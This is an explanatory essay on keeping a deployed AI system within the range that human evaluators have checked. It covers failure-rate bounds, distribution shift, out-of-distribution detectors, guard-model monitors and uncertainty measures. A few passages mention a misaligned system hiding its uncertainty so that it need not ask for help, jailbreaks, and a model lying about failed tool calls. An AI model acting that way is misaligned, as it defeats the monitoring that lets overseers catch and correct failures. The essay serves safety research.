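# Keeping deployed model outputs within regions that human evaluators have verified

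## What it means for a behaviour to be verified, and how deployed systems leave that range

Developers and deployers check how an AI system behaves before they rely on it, but they can only check a sample of cases. Once in use, the system meets cases that nobody checked, and some of these are unlike anything in the sample. Various methods are meant to keep a system within the range that people checked. Some compute how unfamiliar an input is and stop the system when the score is too high. Others have the system decline when it is uncertain, filter its outputs against those of a trusted model, keep its training close to human behaviour, or hand the case to a person.

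All of these methods need some notion of a verified region, meaning the inputs or behaviours to which the human checks can reasonably apply. It includes the checked cases and any unchecked cases similar enough for the same verdict to hold, and most of the difficulty is in deciding which cases are similar enough.

Suppose a health assistant is about to be launched to the public, and clinicians have read its answers to 3,000 questions and judged every one acceptable. That scale is realistic. The survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that HealthBench, a public test for medical language models, has 5,000 conversations and grading criteria from 262 physicians. It also reports that worst-case scores on HealthBench were a third lower than average scores, which suggests that a good average can hide poor answers.

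### What the clinicians' checks could cover

The 3,000 verdicts could support a claim about a type of input, for example, that the assistant handles questions from adults about colds and minor injuries. Engineers who test cars and trains similarly write an operational design domain, which describes the conditions in which the system may run. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, sets one out for automatic trains that covers weather, track, signals and road crossings. An operator can then check in advance whether a new case fits the description, though the description may leave out relevant conditions that nobody thought to list.

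A check can also cover a single output. A clinician who reads an answer before it goes to the patient has checked only that answer to that question. This is the most direct kind of check, and it takes by far the most human effort.

The claim can also be about how often a policy, a rule giving the probability of each output in each situation, fails on average on questions from a given source. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) estimated this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took real conversations between users and an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. They used the share of bad replies to forecast the rate after release. Such a forecast does not cover individual replies, so an assistant with an overall failure rate of 0.1% may still fail every time someone asks about one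 rare drug.

Any claim that a behaviour has been verified depends on an assumption if it extends beyond the checked cases. A claim about a type of input depends on the system behaving similarly for all inputs that fit the same description. A claim about an average depends on future questions coming from the same source as past ones. Even a clinician who approves a single answer assumes that the patient's message describes the patient correctly. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) calls one version of this assumption local generalisation, meaning that an action that was safe for one input is probably safe for a similar one.

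A verdict on one input may not hold for a similar input, because a small difference can change the correct answer. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) gives the example of a spot whose risk jumps once it is larger than 3 mm. A system that encodes size as a single continuous quantity would treat spots of 2.9 mm and 3.1 mm as similar and wrongly apply the verdict on one to the other. The verdict may also not hold because the model responds inconsistently to similar inputs. In a trial with members of the public, reported in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), two participants sent very similar messages describing the symptoms of bleeding around the brain. One received the correct advice to seek emergency care, while the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

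### What 3,000 clean checks show

When a test finds no failures, we can calculate exactly how strongly that supports a low average failure rate. Let p be the probability that the assistant gives a bad answer to a question from the source the clinicians used. If the n questions are independent, the probability of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^n.

Now pick a failure rate ε that would be too high, and suppose that p is in fact above it. The chance of a clean record is then below (1 − ε)^n. Because 1 − ε is never more than e^(−ε), that chance is also below e^(−εn). To make it no larger than some small δ, we need e^(−εn) ≤ δ, which rearranges to

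n ≥ ln(1/δ) / ε.

With that many clean checks, we can say with confidence 1 − δ that the failure rate is at most ε. For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and ln(1/δ) is almost exactly 3, so the bound is about 3/n, or 0.1% for 3,000 clean checks. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, uses the exact expression and gets about 2,995 checks for the same bound.

Whether 0.1% is low enough depends on the traffic. At 100,000 questions a day, it allows 100 bad answers a day. Lowering the bound to one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 checks without a bad answer, which is more than any group of clinicians will do. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to extrapolate from a smaller test. They estimate how likely each test query is to produce the bad behaviour, and find that the largest of these probabilities grows predictably with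 the number of queries. This lets them forecast failures at up to a thousand times the query volume of the test. The method is a real gain, although it gives a forecast rather than a bound.

The bound also depends on the checks being independent. If the 3,000 questions are really 300 questions, each in ten phrasings, an answer that is fine in one phrasing is probably fine in the others, so the ten checks provide less information than ten separate ones would. Kaur applies a standard correction from survey statistics, dividing the number of checks, n, by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of questions in a cluster and ρ is the correlation within it. With m = 10 and a modest ρ of 0.1, the 3,000 checks count as about 1,580 independent ones, and the bound on the failure rate nearly doubles, to 0.19%. Kaur warns that the correction is approximate, but this kind of clustering clearly raises the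 bound.

The larger limitation is that p belongs to one source of questions, so the calculation gives no bound for another source. Kaur argues this with a case in which all the failures lie in a region that the test questions almost never reach and the real questions almost always do. The test would find no failures, but the system would fail nearly every time in use.

Suppose instead that only a share w of the questions in use comes from a source that the 3,000 checked questions did not cover. The overall failure rate can then be as high as (1 − w)ε + w. If w is 5%, that is about 5.1%, almost all of it from the new questions. Checking ten times as many questions of the old kind would barely lower this figure, while recognising the new questions and declining to answer them would lower it much more.

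Even when a test includes every kind of input, the measured accuracy depends on their proportions. Wiesbrock imagines a classifier that gets 95% of cats and 85% of dogs right. A tester with 900 cats and 100 dogs reports 94% accuracy, while a tester with 100 cats and 900 dogs reports 86%. At the actual ratio of dogs to cats in Germany, the accuracy is 90.7%. Either tester could have found this figure by reweighting the results, but this requires at least some test cases of each kind.

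Kaur compared two well-known test sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries. On a standard measure of similarity, the test prompts were about three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. But the real queries were ordinary traffic, and the test sets are meant to imitate attackers, so the test prompts could still be close to real attacks. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could be used to check this.

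### Distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs on which people trained or checked a system and those it receives in use. Inputs from the new distribution are called out-of-distribution, or OOD. *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, Plaut's research agenda from UC Berkeley, gives cases where such a shift did harm or could have. Networks that learned to detect pneumonia on one hospital's X-rays did worse on those from other hospitals. A self-driving car hit a pedestrian partly because it could not identify someone crossing outside a crosswalk. Plaut also counts jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, as a deliberate shift.

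The trial by Bean and colleagues shows how a shift could affect the health assistant. They wrote ten medical scenarios and gave them directly to three language models, which named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. Then 1,298 people worked through the scenarios, some with one of the same models and the rest with whatever they would normally use at home. Those using a model named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and did worse than the other group.

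Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions*, split this fall into steps. Replacing the doctors' wording with the patients' own took accuracy from 95% to 83%. Moving from a single message to a conversation took it to 64%. The remaining drop to 34% came from what people did with the replies. They caution that the size of each step depends on the order of the steps, and that the numbers may not carry over to other settings. The models date from 2024, so the levels are surely out of date as well. The split is still useful. The first 31 points come from distribution shift in the inputs, which a system could in principle notice, but a method that looks only at the assistant's inputs and outputs can't detect what caused the last 30.

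Shift is sometimes milder. Williams and colleagues compared their forecasts for one OpenAI model with what happened after release. Their worst forecast was too low by a factor of 21. They had predicted a certain misuse of the browser tool in 1.7 of every 100,000 conversations and found it in 35.2. Most of that error came from an imperfect reconstruction of the model's working environment. With a perfect reconstruction, the largest error from changes in what users wrote would have been a factor of about 2.5. Ordinary drift therefore looks manageable for a chat product with a fresh sample of its own traffic. Williams and colleagues do not extend this to a sudden change in what a model can do. The method also does not cover very rare events, because a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a one in ten chance of appearing in a sample of a million.

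### The coffee robot and the vase

Some shifts leave the right answer open rather than just making the task harder. Plaut gives the example of a robot that learned to make coffee on a surface holding only mugs and ingredients, but in deployment finds a vase in the way. The training data is consistent with breaking the vase being good, bad or neutral, so neither more data of the same kind nor a better learning algorithm would help.

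The vase example is weaker for a modern robot that runs on a language model, which has learned from its training text that people like their vases whole, but the problem remains. Researchers at Anthropic trained two models on different documents, one set explaining a taste for certain cheeses by their affordability and the other by pro-American values. They then trained both models further on the same cheese preferences. The models ended up with different values because the earlier documents settled which value to learn, which the preference data alone had not done.

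Developers could try to use such documents to settle the open questions in advance, but OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* offers discouraging evidence. The effects of documents about well-behaved or badly behaved AI tended to vanish after the model was trained in reasoning, and they did not extend to more realistic tests of chat and agent behaviour.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) formalises the ambiguity. A training situation is non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for a given wrong goal is also best for the right one. If all but a share α of the training situations are non-distinguishing, and scores run from 0 to 1, a policy that pursues the wrong goal everywhere loses at most α on average. Real training stops a little short of the optimum, and if α is smaller than that shortfall,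 the training objective cannot rule out the wrong policy.

### Plaut's case for detection plus caution

Plaut considers three ways of living with distribution shift without detecting it, and argues that none of them is enough.

The obvious remedy is broader training, which here means putting vases in the training data. Plaut replies that nobody can list every situation in an open environment, and that the world keeps producing situations that did not exist at training time. Broader training still helps, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues measured how much. In their maze games, a mouse could learn to go to the cheese or to the corner where the cheese usually was. With randomly chosen mazes, about 10% had to distinguish the two goals before the mouse learned the right one in two of the three games, and about 1% in the third. A method that picks out mazes where the mouse falls furthest short of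 the best possible score often worked with 1% or less. In the most complicated game, however, one version did worse than random choice because it misjudged the best possible score. The approach also assumes that designers can generate the distinguishing cases and score them correctly, and they will do neither for vases if they have never thought of them.

Developers sometimes have to rely on a system generalising correctly, despite the problem Plaut illustrates with the vase. Carlsmith, in *Giving AIs safe motivations*, points out that some inputs are too dangerous to test, such as those that would give a powerful AI a genuine chance to escape human control, so its behaviour on them has to be inferred from its behaviour on safe inputs. Generalisation is at least partly predictable. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) examined how far a trait that a model picks up from training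 in one narrow domain spreads to another. For a given pair of domains, the relationship between the trait in the two domains was much the same across model families and sizes. The same regularity makes the spread hard to limit, since adjusting the usual training settings could not generally reduce it without also reducing what the model learned in the original domain.

The remaining option is to have someone watch the system all the time. Plaut objects that there are too few people to do this, that they react too slowly, and that an AI supervisor can misgeneralise like any other AI. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) provides evidence that people also stop paying attention. In its study, 1,053 paid testers approved or refused a coding agent's commands, and partway through, the experimenters swapped in a clearly dangerous one. Only 13.6% of the testers caught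 it, and the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. The exact size of this gap is somewhat suspect, because the study supports the company's own product and the testers had no projects of their own at stake.

The same source reports that users rejected 3% of requests to run a single command but 39% of the agent's proposed plans, which suggests that supervision is still useful for larger decisions. Perhaps the plans were worse, but it would also make sense if people think harder about a few important questions than about hundreds of small ones.

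Plaut makes roughly this proposal. The system should detect when it is uncertain or in an unfamiliar situation, and ask for help. Until help comes, it should do nothing or take a default action known to be safe. One person could then oversee many systems. Plaut acknowledges that detecting unfamiliar situations does not address failures that were already present in training but went unnoticed, or harm from several agents that are each safe alone. A misaligned system might also hide its uncertainty to avoid asking, so Plaut suggests making asking part of how the system learns its goals rather than adding it afterwards as a guard. To these gaps we can add cases where the clinicians' own verdicts were wrong.

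### The parts of a restriction

In the health assistant, a restriction of this kind starts with a score meant to measure how familiar an input is or how reliable an output is. The score might be the distance between a new question and the nearest of the 3,000 questions, computed in the model's internal representation, or it might be the model's confidence in its answer.

Next comes a threshold, the value of the score at which the assistant stops answering by itself. Say that 10,000 questions arrive, and that the model's own answer would be acceptable for 9,800 of them and bad for 200. The threshold rejects 1,500 questions, among them 180 of the bad ones. Three numbers describe the result:

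- The answer rate, the share of inputs the system answers itself, is 85%. Much of the literature calls this coverage.
- The selective error, the error rate among the inputs it answers, is 20 in 8,500, or about 0.24%. Without the threshold it would have been 2%.
- The false rejection rate, the share of acceptable cases that it wrongly rejects, is 1,320 in 9,800, or about 13%.

No one of these numbers means much by itself. An assistant that rejects nearly everything can have a selective error of zero.

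The system must then handle the 1,500 in some way. It can abstain, which means withholding the model's own answer and instead refusing, handing over to a clinician, or using a fallback such as a standard message with the emergency number. The choice among these matters as much as the score, because a refusal may be harmless for someone with a cold but disastrous for someone with bleeding around the brain.

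Finally, somebody has to renew the checks, because people's questions will come to differ from the old 3,000. *Deployment-Centered Evaluation* (2026) followed an assistant inside a hospital's electronic records through four and a half months of live use and measured success by clinicians' feedback on individual queries. This method checks the questions people actually ask, but it counts a wrong answer as a success if a busy clinician accepts it.

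## Detecting inputs unlike those that were checked

A detector that stops a system on unfamiliar inputs needs a score that separates them from familiar ones. Researchers developed most of these scores on image classifiers, which assign a picture to one of a fixed list of classes, and later applied them to language models. The best-known scores use the classifier's confidence, the input's distance from familiar examples, or the probability of the input itself.

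### Maximum softmax probability and AUROC

For each class k, a classifier's last layer outputs a number z_k, the logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

p_k = e^(z_k) / Σ_j e^(z_j)

The maximum softmax probability is the largest of the p_k, and the detector stops an input if this value is below a threshold. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) proposed it as a baseline in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*. They warned against reading the value as the probability that the prediction is correct, because a network trained on handwritten digits gave random noise an average of 91%. But a detector only needs familiar and unfamiliar inputs to score differently, and real digits usually scored even higher than the noise.

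The standard measure of how well a score separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input gets a more unfamiliar score than a randomly chosen familiar one, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Hendrycks and Gimpel reached 0.95 with a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of object, when the unfamiliar images were of scenes. For a network that labels parts of speech in newspaper text, the AUROC was 0.80 on tweets but only 0.61 on blogs, which are more like newspaper text.

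The AUROC does not depend on the threshold or on how common unfamiliar inputs are. This makes detectors easy to compare, but one with a high AUROC can still raise many false alarms. A detector with an AUROC of 0.96 may well have to stop 20% of familiar questions to catch 95% of unfamiliar ones. If 100 of the health assistant's 10,000 questions are unfamiliar, that detector stops 95 of them along with 1,980 familiar ones.

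### Mahalanobis distance

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, looked inside the network instead. They ran the training images through it and recorded each image's features f(x), the numbers in the layer just before the last. They then averaged the features of each class c to get a centre μ_c, and computed one covariance matrix Σ for how features vary around their centres. The score of a new input is its squared Mahalanobis distance from the nearest centre:

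D(x) = min_c (f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c)

Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ makes a displacement add less to the score in directions where familiar features vary more. If familiar features have a standard deviation of 10 in one direction and 1 in another, a displacement of 5 adds 0.25 to the score in the first direction and 25 in the second.

In a test of a CIFAR-10 network with photographs of house numbers as the unfamiliar images, this raised the AUROC from 0.90 for maximum softmax probability to 0.94. Lee and colleagues then raised it to 0.99 by combining the scores from several layers and slightly altering each image before scoring it, to make familiar and unfamiliar images easier to tell apart.

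### Likelihood under a generative model

A generative model learns a probability distribution p(x) over inputs, which can be used to stop any input whose likelihood is low. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018) found that this method can fail badly. Models trained on CIFAR-10 gave higher likelihoods to images of house numbers than to images like those they were trained on. The models seemed to have captured low-level pixel statistics rather than what the pictures showed.

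An input can also have a high likelihood without being typical. If we draw points from a standard normal distribution in 1,000 dimensions, nearly all of them lie about √1,000 ≈ 32 from the origin, even though the density is highest at the origin. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019) therefore tested whether inputs had a typical likelihood rather than a high one. This solved many of the hard cases, but results for the same pair of datasets varied drastically between generative models.

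### New kinds of object and new appearances

Whether a detector should stop an unfamiliar image depends on what has changed. In a semantic shift, the image shows a new kind of object, such as an airplane given to a classifier of cats and dogs, so none of the classifier's labels is correct. In a covariate shift, a known kind of object has a new appearance, such as a cartoon of a cat. One of the labels is still correct, so we usually want the classifier to find it rather than have the detector stop the image.

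Engineers design image classifiers to ignore many changes in appearance, so a classifier's output is a poor way to detect those changes. For the health assistant, clumsy wording counts as a change in appearance, while a disease that none of the 3,000 checked questions mentions is a new kind of case. A detector that stopped every clumsily worded question would turn away many of the people the assistant is meant to help.

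### Li and colleagues' objection

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that the usual scores are poor measures of whether an input comes from a different distribution than the training data. Confidence measures how sure the classifier is of its label, and Mahalanobis distance measures how far the input's features are from those of the training images. An input from another distribution can still get a confident label and have features close to those of the training images.

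They found that classifiers can be unsure about familiar inputs and confident about unfamiliar ones. Some ImageNet photographs show several objects and so have more than one correct label. Classifiers are unsure about these images even though they are familiar, and confidence scores separated them from images of new classes with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Classifiers were also often sure about images of striped textures, which belong to none of their classes. Across 14 models and three unfamiliar datasets, a confidence threshold that let through 95% of familiar images also let through 66.5% of unfamiliar ones. With BART, an older language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, about 95% of unfamiliar sentence pairs based on image captions got through, which is no better than chance.

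To study detection by distance, Li and colleagues used two ResNets and two vision transformers, all trained on ImageNet-1k, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The unfamiliar images came from ImageNet-OOD, which has similar photographs of other classes, from Textures, and from iNaturalist, which has plants and animals. For each combination of network and unfamiliar dataset, they trained an "oracle", a linear classifier that learned from the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images, and tested it on held-back images. Even with access to unfamiliar images in training, which a real detector lacks, the oracle could not cleanly separate the harder datasets from the familiar images.

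Li and colleagues call the oracle's remaining error irreducible, which is a little strong, because a nonlinear classifier might reduce it using the same features. But a generic distance computed without any unfamiliar examples is unlikely to do better than the oracle.

Much of the other error came from irrelevant features. Li and colleagues found the directions in which the pooled familiar and unfamiliar features varied most, and kept the 32, 64, 128 or 256 that gave Mahalanobis distance its best AUROC. This raised the AUROC by over 10 percentage points on average and, for the vision transformers, nearly closed the gap to the oracle. However, the choice did not transfer between datasets. In the smaller vision transformer, the 32 directions that improved detection of ImageNet-OOD worsened detection of Textures and iNaturalist. A designer would need to know which shift to expect to choose the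 right directions.

Sometimes a network has not learned the features needed to detect an unfamiliar input. Li and colleagues trained a network that distinguished airplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy, then gave it pictures of dogs. The dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with the cats', and Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of only 0.537, where 0.5 is chance. The network had not learned features that separate cats from dogs because it did not need them to tell cats from airplanes and trucks.

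Generative models at least estimate the distribution of inputs, p(x), but judging whether x comes from elsewhere requires the ratio p(x | elsewhere) / p(x), which depends on what other inputs might turn up. Li and colleagues illustrate this with familiar values from a normal distribution with mean 0 and unfamiliar values from one with mean 2, both with standard deviation 1. Ranking values by their true density under the familiar distribution gives an AUROC of about 0.86, because it treats −2 as just as suspicious as 2. Ranking larger values as more suspicious gives 0.92, but choosing that ranking requires knowing where the unfamiliar values lie.

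### Ensembles, outlier exposure and scale

A common suggestion is to train an ensemble of networks on the same task and treat disagreement between them as a sign that the training data did not determine the answer. Li and colleagues point out that such disagreement shrinks as the training data grows, even though unfamiliar inputs remain. In their test, which represented uncertainty in a network's last layer, detection got worse with more data. The test does not rule out ensembles in general, because whole networks might still disagree about inputs for which the data does not determine the answer, like the coffee robot's vase.

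In outlier exposure, developers also train the network on unrelated images, teaching it to assign equal probability to every class for those images. On CIFAR-10, this improved detection on most tests with new kinds of object, though not on handwritten digits. It also reduced accuracy by over 10% when familiar objects had new appearances. Adding a class for "anything else" can also miss some new kinds of object. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the "anything else" class. The network then recognised bottles and cans as foreign, but not hamsters and mice.

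Large pretrained models help, as Li and colleagues accept. At the same 95% threshold, maximum softmax probability failed to flag 77% of ImageNet-OOD images with a standard ResNet-50 and 56% with the largest vision transformer, which was pretrained on internet-scale data. With that transformer, the oracle's AUROC was still more than 5 points short of perfect.

Some of the other models that did best had been pretrained on a collection that included the supposedly unfamiliar images, so the test is not a valid measure of how well detectors handle unfamiliar inputs. This matters less for a verified region, because we want to stop any kind of input on which nobody has checked the model's answers, even if it appeared in the training data.

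Detectors have produced good benchmark results for a decade, but their performance depends on the kind of shift. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) cut the share of unfamiliar images wrongly accepted from 34.7% to 4.3%, while still accepting 95% of familiar ones. *BootOOD* (2025) notes that detectors added to an already trained classifier often stop improving when the new classes resemble the old. *MOOD* (2026) tested detectors in 264 settings on models that predict the properties of materials. Every detector that had no labelled examples of the shift had a median AUROC within 0.01 of chance (0.5), and detectors trained on labelled examples averaged only 0.54.

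I would therefore trust a detector for a shift its designers could describe and test, and expect much less of it elsewhere.

### When detection can be learned

Theory helps explain this unevenness. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) study when an algorithm can learn from familiar examples alone to detect unfamiliar inputs. They prove that detection fails in general if familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap, and that it can fail even if they do not. They conclude that we should not expect one algorithm to work everywhere.

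Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, give extra assumptions under which a detector for unfamiliar inputs can be learned. Any finite sample is consistent with infinitely many familiar distributions, so an input right next to a familiar example might still be unfamiliar. One sufficient assumption is that familiar and unfamiliar inputs are always more than some distance τ apart. Their procedure accepts an input only if no unfamiliar distribution consistent with the sample could have produced it, which under this assumption means accepting everything within τ of a familiar example and rejecting the rest. It never accepts an unfamiliar input, and it wrongly rejects fewer familiar ones as the sample grows. They get similar results without the gap if either distribution has a smooth enough density.

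The assumption can fail, as it does for the skin spot whose risk jumps at 3 mm, because there is no gap between 2.9 mm and 3.1 mm. The sample may also have to be enormous. If familiar inputs were spread evenly over a 20-dimensional cube 10τ wide, covering even half of it with balls of radius τ would take more than 10^20 examples. Real data fills far less of the space, which is presumably why detectors work as well as they do.

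*Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) extends an earlier proof about detectors that rely on a single score. The proof shows that, unless the score practically identifies the input, some other distribution produces exactly the same spread of scores, so no threshold can tell the two distributions apart. If the score were the length of a question, for example, any other set of questions with the same lengths would pass.

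### Language models

It is often unclear which inputs count as unfamiliar to a language model. Developers seldom publish the training data, so an outsider can't check whether it contained a given kind of input. The training data is also the wrong standard for a verified region. The health assistant may have trained on thousands of documents about a rare drug that appears in none of the 3,000 checked questions. A detector fitted to the training data would not flag questions about that drug.

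The detector should compare new inputs with the checked cases, but there are few of them. If the model represents each question by 4,096 numbers, a covariance matrix estimated from 3,000 questions has no inverse, so developers cannot apply the Mahalanobis formula directly. They can use fewer features or adjust the matrix, but they then have to decide which differences matter without having seen the unfamiliar cases.

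In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) trained their own guard models, which classify conversations as safe or unsafe, so that they could leave certain failures out of the training data and then test for them. Their seven test sets include jailbreaks, extreme flattery, insecure code and lies about failed tool calls. They also tried adding two detectors to the guard, one based on Mahalanobis distance and the other on perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is under a language model. They set every threshold to flag 1% of familiar safe conversations. They then translated safe conversations into Swahili to test inputs that are unfamiliar but harmless.

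| Monitor | Unfamiliar failures caught, on average | Harmless Swahili conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Guard model | 38.8% | 0.0% |
| Five guard models | 37.1% | 0.0% |
| Guard and perplexity | 43.1% | 10.9% |
| Guard and Mahalanobis distance | 44.8% | 98.4% |
| Guard and both detectors | 45.7% | 97.8% |
| Guard and Mahalanobis distance, with 20 Swahili examples added | 44.8% | 7.6% |

The detectors' gain of four to seven points is modest but worth having. In another family of models, a small guard model with a detector did at least as well as one 20 times larger without a detector. The five guard models were no better than one because their outputs were too similar. Every method caught less than 2% of the insecure code and less than 20% of each kind of deception about tools.

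The Swahili result shows that a threshold can flag only 1% of familiar conversations but nearly all of a harmless new kind. Developers can reduce these false alarms by adding a few of the new conversations to the familiar set once people have confirmed they are harmless. Twenty were enough for Swahili, but a new language is an unusually uniform shift, and a more mixed one would probably need more examples.

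In *Trust The Typical*, Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) report much stronger results. They fitted a detector to about 40,000 safe prompts, using three models that turn text into vectors, and scored each new prompt by its position relative to the nearest safe prompts. On one test of offensive language, the detector wrongly flagged 2.0% of safe texts when set to catch 95% of harmful ones, compared with 75.2% for the best existing method. But the safe prompts were mostly instructions to an assistant, while the harmful texts came from other datasets with their own style and length, so the detector may partly have learned to tell the datasets apart. Ganguly and colleagues also argue that attacks must depart from ordinary language. Many jailbreaks do, but a person can ask for something harmful in an ordinary sentence.

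*Useful Features, Backward Scores* (Saghir, 2026) reports a detector that separated spam from normal messages with an AUROC of 0.919, which fell to 0.530 when Saghir compared only messages of similar length. For hate speech, a distance score fitted to 200–250 normal examples had an AUROC of 0.444, meaning it tended to rate hate speech as more normal than normal text. A classifier trained on labelled examples reached 0.644 with the same features, so they did contain useful information.

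The reversal happens because distance depends on spread as well as position. A group's mean squared distance from the familiar centre is the squared distance of its own centre plus its variance. If familiar inputs are centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and unfamiliar ones on 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.5, the mean squared distance is 1 for the familiar group and 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 for the unfamiliar group, so the unfamiliar group looks more normal. Saghir used small models and found no reversal on several other tasks, so this is a risk to test for rather than a general rule.

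### Agents and streams of inputs

An agent takes many steps, which gives a detector more data and sometimes lets it act before the task fails. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) describes lightweight monitors trained only on successful runs. The monitors used the content of each step, the model's uncertainty about its words, and records of the agent's actions. When a monitor flagged a run, the system returned to the last step at which the agent had gathered facts and continued from there. This rescued 45% of failed runs, compared with 16% for a control that only resampled, and raised the overall success rate from 52% to 73%. Dubey makes no claim about detecting fabricated results, because the agents fabricated too few for a proper test.

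A score too weak to judge one input may still reveal a shift across many. Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022), in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, test a whole batch at once. They train new classifiers to agree with the deployed one on its training data but disagree with it as much as possible on the batch. They then repeat this with a fresh batch of familiar inputs for comparison. If the classifiers manage to disagree clearly more often on the first batch, the training data is not enough to determine the right answers for it.

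The test works with as few as ten inputs. It can't identify which of them to block, but it could show a hospital when to repeat its checks. Because it uses only the inputs, it would miss a change in the correct answers, such as one caused by a new treatment guideline.

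## How well a model's uncertainty marks unchecked territory

A designer can also make a system stop when the model is uncertain about its answer, rather than when the input looks unusual. Plaut treats uncertainty as a useful proxy for distribution shift when nobody can measure the shift directly, as often happens with language models. The proxy works only if uncertainty rises in unfamiliar cases, and it rises much more in some of these cases than in others.

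### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Suppose a couple asks the health assistant whether their next child will be a girl. Even a perfectly informed model should put the probability at about one half. Statisticians call this aleatoric uncertainty, meaning uncertainty that comes from chance. If the couple instead asks for the maximum dose of a rare drug, there is a definite answer, and a model that is unsure lacks the knowledge. This uncertainty is epistemic, meaning the right data would remove it.

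Epistemic uncertainty should rise outside the verified region, but aleatoric uncertainty can be high even for a question that the clinicians have checked many times. A threshold on total uncertainty could therefore block the couple's first question unnecessarily.

Even a perfect estimate of epistemic uncertainty would not flag a drug that is well covered in the model's training data if no clinician has checked the model's answers about it. A detector fitted to the training data would miss it too.

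### How each estimate is computed

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and computes a softmax probability for every possible next token. If a multiple-choice question calls for a single letter, the probability of the chosen letter can serve as the model's confidence. For longer answers, a common choice is the average log-probability of the tokens. Both measures require access to the probabilities, which developers often withhold. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) reports tests of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in which the probabilities were unavailable.

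An ensemble of separately trained networks can separate the two kinds of uncertainty, at least in principle. Let p_i be the probabilities from network i, and p̄ their average over all the networks. The entropy H(p) = −Σ_k p_k ln p_k measures how spread out a distribution is. Then

H(p̄) = (average of the H(p_i)) + (disagreement between the networks).

The average entropy estimates the aleatoric part of the uncertainty, and the disagreement between networks estimates the epistemic part. If two networks both give "yes" and "no" a probability of one half, the total is ln 2 ≈ 0.69 and the disagreement is zero. If one network gives "yes" a probability of 1 and the other gives "no" a probability of 1, the total is again 0.69, but all of it is disagreement. The split fails if the networks make the same mistake, because the disagreement is then low even though the answer is wrong.

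Training several large language models is expensive, so researchers more often sample several answers from one model. The simplest measure is the share of samples that give the most common answer. Semantic entropy, which Farquhar and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2024, groups the samples by meaning, usually with another language model, and computes the entropy over the groups.

Suppose the health assistant answers ten times how much paracetamol an adult can take in a day. Seven answers mean 4 g, though one reads "4,000 mg" and another "eight 500 mg tablets". Two mean 3 g and one means 2 g. The semantic entropy is

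−(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.80.

If ten answers all meant 4 g but each used different words, the entropy over wordings would be ln 10 ≈ 2.30, the maximum for ten samples. Grouping the answers by meaning removes this false alarm. But the resulting semantic entropy measures inconsistency, which is related to ignorance but not the same thing. It would be zero if all ten answers meant 10 g, a dangerous overdose. It would be high if the model were asked to name one symptom of flu and the samples gave fever, cough and aching muscles, all of which are right.

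A designer can also ask any model to state its confidence as a number, but the number can be hard to interpret. Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, told 14 models to report a confidence of 0 whenever they gave no real answer. Depending on the model, between 7% and 80% of abstentions came with a 0. Most models tended to report 1 instead, and two Claude models usually gave values such as 0.95, perhaps meaning that they were confident in the decision to abstain. A system that applies a threshold to stated confidence could easily treat such an abstention as a confident answer.

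Probes use the model's internal activations instead of its output. A researcher records the activations for labelled questions and trains a small, usually linear, classifier on them to predict whether the model will answer correctly or whether the question has an answer. This requires access to the model's internals, and a probe may not detect kinds of failure that are missing from the labelled questions.

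### Calibration and ranking

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, 80% of the answers to which it gives a probability of 80% are correct. If a model were calibrated, its designer could keep the chance of an error below 1% by having it abstain unless its confidence exceeded 99%, and would need no labelled data to choose that threshold.

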